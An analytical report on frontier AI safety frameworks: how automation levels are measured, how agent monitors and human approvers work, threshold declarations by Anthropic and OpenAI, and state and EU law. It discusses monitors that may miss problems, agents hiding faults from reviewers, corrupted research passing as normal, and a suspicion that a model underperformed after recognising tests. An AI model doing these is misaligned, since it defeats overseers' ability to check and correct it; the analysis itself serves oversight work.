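Raj reports that an online monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research and engineering agents before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions in August, and it would have needed over 17,000 full-time reviewers to have a person spend ten seconds on each. At this scale, people can approve finished pieces of work but not the steps that led to them.

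The slower system that examines transcripts afterwards flags one or two in every thousand, according to Business Today. It flags 100,000 a week, which implies that it examines between 50 and 100 million. About 50 cases a week reach a person this way, or roughly one in every one to two million transcripts.

The monitoring counts leave out the engineers who assign the work and see what comes back, so these figures don't mean that most of the work is at AL5. They do mean that the 50 cases cannot stand in for supervision. If the engineers stopped reading what they approved, hardly any human checking would remain, but the task would still look like AL4 on paper. The low rate of blocked decisions, about one in 47,000, doesn't show which level applies either, since well-behaved agents and a monitor that misses problems would both produce it.

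A company can test whether its approvers are nominal by planting faults in the work they review. It might slip twenty patches with known errors into an engineer's queue. If she approves all twenty, her true rate of catching such errors is probably below 14%, at the 95% confidence level. A framework could count approval as supervision only where reviewers catch, say, four-fifths of planted faults, and treat the rest of the work as AL5. The faults would have to resemble what a capable agent might hide, because catching typing errors is little evidence that a reviewer would catch those.

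This would make the level a better description of supervision, but a framework concerned with what a model *could* do would still need to test the model's ability separately, with the approvals removed.

### What would make the boundaries firmer

**Worked examples** are the easiest improvement to make. Epoch's companion document already illustrates each level with typical cases, but raters need these least. Fifty hard cases, such as the duplicate-text experiment, would help more if each were published with a rating and a reason. Raters could then compare a new task with the nearest example, much as courts use earlier decisions. New examples would have to be added regularly as research changed, and a company shouldn't choose them alone, since it could settle every hard case in its own favour.

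A company can allow for wrong ratings by setting its trigger with a wide margin. If it wants a safeguard in place before AI leads 40% of its research, it could set the trigger at a measured 25%. With raters who catch only 60% of AL4 tasks and wrongly rate 3% of other tasks as AL4, a true share of 40% would be measured as 26%, so the trigger would go off just before the true share reached 40%. But with the more generous raters from the earlier example, it would go off at a true share of about 13%. A company that doesn't know which kind of raters it has must accept many early alarms, which is tolerable if the safeguard is extra logging but much less so if it is a pause.

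A trigger can also include a margin by requiring a rise of two levels, because raters who can't separate AL3 from AL4 will seldom confuse AL2 with AL4. For example, a duty could begin when an important task that was clearly at AL2 last year is clearly at AL4 now. This rule would miss a task that started at AL3 and then reached AL4, so it could only supplement a fixed trigger.

When duties increase gradually with automation, an error in either direction does less harm. Suppose a rule made independent staff recheck a share of agents' output equal to a tenth of the AL4 share. A company that reported 26% would recheck 2.6% of the output, and if the true figure were 15%, it should have rechecked 1.5%. The mistake would waste some effort, but no duty would start or stop because of it. The US federal road safety agency did something similar in 2021, when it ordered companies to report crashes involving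 Level 2 systems as well as those involving higher levels, with lighter reporting rules for Level 2. Whether a car belonged at Level 2 or Level 3 then mattered less, because crashes at both levels were covered. This approach suits sampling, logging and reporting, but not decisions that a company can't take by degrees, such as whether to start a training run.

For those decisions, the strongest rule a company could adopt is probably to presume that a threshold has been crossed when there is doubt. Anthropic had such a rule until it rewrote its framework in February 2026. Suppose the trigger is 25% of the work at AL4, and raters find 15% clearly at that level and another 15% doubtful. A company that counts only the clear cases is below the trigger, while one that also counts the doubtful cases reaches 30% and must act. The presumption also gives a company a reason to collect better evidence,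 since each doubtful task it can show to be at AL3 lowers the total, whereas without the presumption it benefits from leaving the evidence unclear.

The drawback of this rule is that the threshold in effect moves to the point where cases stop being clear. If most tasks stay borderline for years, the company will bear the full duty for years, whether or not the danger has arrived. The rule therefore works best with a trigger that is already well defined. Applying it to a phrase like "close direction" would be harsh, because it would punish the company for the drafters' vagueness.

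Outside raters address the problem that a company has an interest in the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures such as the automation index, verify safety practices and report incidents. METR's comparison of Anthropic's August risk report with private data gives some idea of what outside evaluators can add. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL reports.

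Independence is partly a matter of degree. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, but the companies it evaluates give it access to models and let it use them for free, and a company could withdraw both. Readers also can't check the findings METR redacts, and Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR itself thought this left people relying on its judgment more than would be ideal.

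Vagueness also affects outside evaluators. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. An evaluator rating the duplicate-text experiment would face the same choice between a call and a course correction as the company's own staff. Evaluators should therefore publish how often they agree with one another, as well as whether they agree with the company.

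They could re-rate 400 randomly chosen tasks instead of repeating the whole index. This would estimate the AL4 share to within about four points, not counting any errors of their own. That is precise enough to distinguish a true share of 15% from one of 26%, but not to tell whether a company had just crossed a line at 25%.

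## What happened when models came near a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have faced several borderline cases. At first, neither company could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, but both applied the safeguards anyway. In autumn 2026, both began declaring that models had reached thresholds.

| Date | Model | Threshold | What the company declared | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
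| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic: help with known weapons | Not ruled out | ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI: High in biology | Treated as reached | Extra safeguards at release |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | Treated as reached | Extra safeguards at release |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic: entry-level AI research | Not reached | None, though Anthropic published a sabotage report it had promised earlier |
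| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity | Reached | Delays and limited access |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: High in self-improvement | Not reached | None |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's current and expected models | Anthropic: doubled pace of progress | Reached, mainly on a forecast | Possible outside review, but no automatic pause |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI: High in self-improvement | Reached | More monitoring and containment |

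### Safeguards without a finding

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its policy required ASL-3 safeguards unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the weapons threshold. Anthropic had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that a later one might need more protection. It applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without determining whether the model needed it, and kept the option of removing the protections if further tests cleared the model. Anthropic could move quickly because, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had started preparing the safeguards before any of its models required them.

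Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers as they pass and block those that would help someone make a weapon. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. One control caps how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. If the weights filled a terabyte and the cap were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need more than a day to copy them out, which would give the security team time to notice.

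This case is good evidence that a threshold can bind a company. Anthropic couldn't show that the model was safe enough without added safeguards, so it accepted the higher computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests that came with them. It later credited the policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards.

However, Anthropic had also narrowed the standard just before applying it. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to 22 May. On 14 May, Anthropic had changed a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security must stop. The old text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and there are good reasons not to hold up a release over the hardest attackers to stop. Still, eight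 days before its if-then commitment was triggered, the company changed the safeguards that commitment required.

The provisional wording also confused a commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, who asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. The commenter also asked whether this distinction meant that the company had technically kept an earlier commitment.

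OpenAI took the same precautionary approach in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached High, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and help from outside experts, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and act for its user, as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

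More than a year later, the rating was still a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of four tests of knowledge that a novice would need in a laboratory. It answered about 56% of virology questions correctly, while a score of 31% would put a human expert at about the 80th percentile. It scored 41% on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, below the experts' mark of 54%. OpenAI kept the model at High and noted that laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion.

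### Eight weeks in a laboratory

One such study had already finished. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model how someone could build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that biologists use to carry genes into cells.

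The researchers gave 77 participants access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence consisted of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

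Four people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With five successes in the control group, about 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be significant under their statistical test. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

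The people with AI did better on smaller measures. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without AI, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

That range, from a slight hindrance to a large help, is too wide to show whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. The study makes a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, at least for people like these. More practised users might have got more out of the same models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But the study may also overstate the real risk, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which attackers would have to find for themselves.

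The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Anthropic, which had supported the trial, observed that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company that waited for a clear answer would always get it for older models, not its newest ones. The presumption in Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this problem by putting the safeguards in place while the company looked for the answer.

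### Astra and the Critical threshold

In cybersecurity, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 as a precaution, again without proof that the model had reached the threshold. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical, the first model to do so.

Public benchmarks had not been enough. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

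The most persuasive evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

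These attacks left little doubt about what Astra could do to those two products, but the threshold concerns "many hardened real-world critical systems" and covers flaws of every severity. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for its predecessor. These included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of the threshold, though a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that Astra had not yet beaten "many" hardened systems.

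The declaration led OpenAI to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, with a programme for defenders to follow. The model available to everyone else refused 91.5% of harmful requests in tests that tried to trick it, compared with 59% for the previous model. The new monitors could also interrupt innocent work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

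OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the declaration and less than four weeks after the first warning. The framework allowed the release once the company judged its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's leadership made that judgment after the company's internal advisory group had considered the evidence.

It is also hard to say how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra. It held back a larger training run until 28 August while it tightened security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the extra work. The pause on Astra work that lacked the new controls is easier to attribute to the threshold, because OpenAI announced it along with the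 possible Critical rating.

Some of OpenAI's later restraint seems to have had little to do with capability ratings. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and InfoCom cites a report linking it to a series of security incidents. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, explaining in November that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A framework with only capability thresholds would not necessarily have required either decision.

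### The declarations about AI research

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both declared that their models had reached a threshold for AI R&D, but neither had said that a model could replace its research staff.

OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement compares a model to a capable mid-career research engineer working as an assistant, but the company uses tests to assess whether a model has reached it. One test uses 41 real faults from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra fixed 32 of them (78%), which was below the company's indicative threshold. In other tests, the model had to speed up code for OpenAI's chips, shorten the training of a small language model, and improve an existing model through further training. OpenAI cautioned that success at shortening the small model's training does not show that a model could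 design and run training at the frontier.

On this evidence, OpenAI rated Astra below High on 3 September. Three days later it announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. Both statements can be true, since an intern is more junior than the mid-career engineer used to define High. But an outsider would struggle to tell how close the intern was to the threshold, because OpenAI uses different job descriptions to announce progress and to trigger safeguards.

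In the next determination, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold but its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. Mowshowitz was struck by a large jump on the test that involves training a small language model. He thinks the tests are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model, but not by themselves.

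OpenAI responded mainly with internal controls, expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening containment during training and evaluation. It reasoned that corrupted research might pass for ordinary work until it harmed a later model, which is close to the argument for intermediate triggers. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra, since its framework allows release at the High level with sufficient safeguards.

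In November, Anthropic determined that the acceleration test was met, relying more on a forecast than on any single model. Around the same time, the company delayed initial training by six weeks, though its policy did not automatically require a delay. InfoCom reports that Anthropic said it had made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below both of the company's AI R&D levels. That finding is now old enough that it is weak evidence about the company's current models.

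### Why an attack settled more than a job

OpenAI could be confident about Astra's attacks because each one either worked or failed, and one success was enough to show the ability. The laboratory trial also had a concrete task, but it was meant to measure how much AI changed people's chances of success. That required two groups, many participants and enough successes in each group to compare. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is even harder to assess, because nobody can run a second copy of the company without AI to see how fast it progresses.

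When a threshold is written as a job description, a single test result can't settle whether a model has reached it. An impressive result doesn't prove that the model can do the whole job, and after a failure someone can always ask whether better tools would have helped. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic ended up asking its staff for their opinions.

So a concrete task did help, but mostly to show that a model had crossed a threshold, and it is much less useful for showing that a model hasn't. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, it will fail twenty independent attempts in a row about 36% of the time, and testers might wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

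Results can also conflict. OpenAI's tests for the High threshold in biology showed GPT-6.2 Astra doing slightly worse than the previous version, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects, though he has no proof, that the model did worse on some tests because it recognised them as tests. A company that relies on test scores needs some assurance that they reflect the model's full ability.

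The tests for self-improvement gave OpenAI a clearer basis for a decision than Anthropic's survey did, but someone still had to judge what score on 41 faults amounts to a useful engineering assistant. If that score is too high, models will trigger the threshold late, however carefully the company runs the test. OpenAI must also keep changing the tests, since models eventually do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish between models.

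A trigger for delegated execution could use a concrete task in the same way. A company might give an agent ten past training failures, each with a one-sentence request, and let an engineer only approve or reject each result. If the agent repaired eight, that would show it could do this kind of work at AL4. The test would not show how much of the company's research was at that level, but it would give the company a definite date for tightening its controls.

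### What the law adds

Companies wrote their first frameworks as voluntary promises. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have since added duties to these frameworks.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary to sign, but tied to duties in the EU AI Act |
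| Must thresholds be measurable? | No | No | Yes, for the main catastrophic risks |
| Must a company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed |
| Who enforces it? | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general, with a new oversight office | The European Commission, under the AI Act |

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law expressly allows several tiers of thresholds, so a company could adopt a graded scale of automation, but the law doesn't require one. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size, though a lawsuit would also bring unwelcome publicity.

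A vague threshold would be hard to enforce in California, because the attorney general would have to show that the company had failed to follow its own framework. If a requirement applies only when the company determines that a model has crossed a threshold, a company that hasn't decided may not have broken it. The law also lets a company change its framework as a model approaches a threshold, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

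In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model with that rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, which it did not think this one could. It denied breaking the law but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Even when a company declares that a model has reached a threshold, it can disagree with outsiders about what it must do next.

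Whether a promise is legally binding may also depend on which document a company treats as its legal framework. Anthropic says it meets these transparency requirements through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. If a promise appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, breaking it might not break the law. This is a particular risk for thresholds on AI research, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and faster research is at most an early cause of such an event.

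New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so New York would probably treat a vague threshold much as California would. The penalties are somewhat higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The oversight office in the Department of Financial Services may be able to question unclear wording before it leads to a lawsuit.

The European Code has stricter rules on wording. Companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers, based on what models can do, for the main risks, including weapons, cyberattack and loss of control over AI. They must include at least one tier that their current models have not reached. In August 2026, the Commission was due to gain the power to fine providers that breach their duties under the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

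A threshold such as replacing an entire research staff would be hard to reconcile with the Code unless the company specified how to measure it. The ability to attack a named class of software would fit much better. The share of work done at AL4 is measurable, but it describes how a company uses its models, so it could only supplement a tier based on ability.

Requiring a number would still leave some judgment, because a company could choose an easy measurement that is only loosely connected to the danger. OpenAI wants to base shared standards partly on a score as exact as perplexity, but accepts that people will still have to interpret them. The Code offers some protection when the evidence is uncertain, because companies are supposed to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. This gives a regulator grounds to question a company that waits for proof that a model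 has crossed the threshold.
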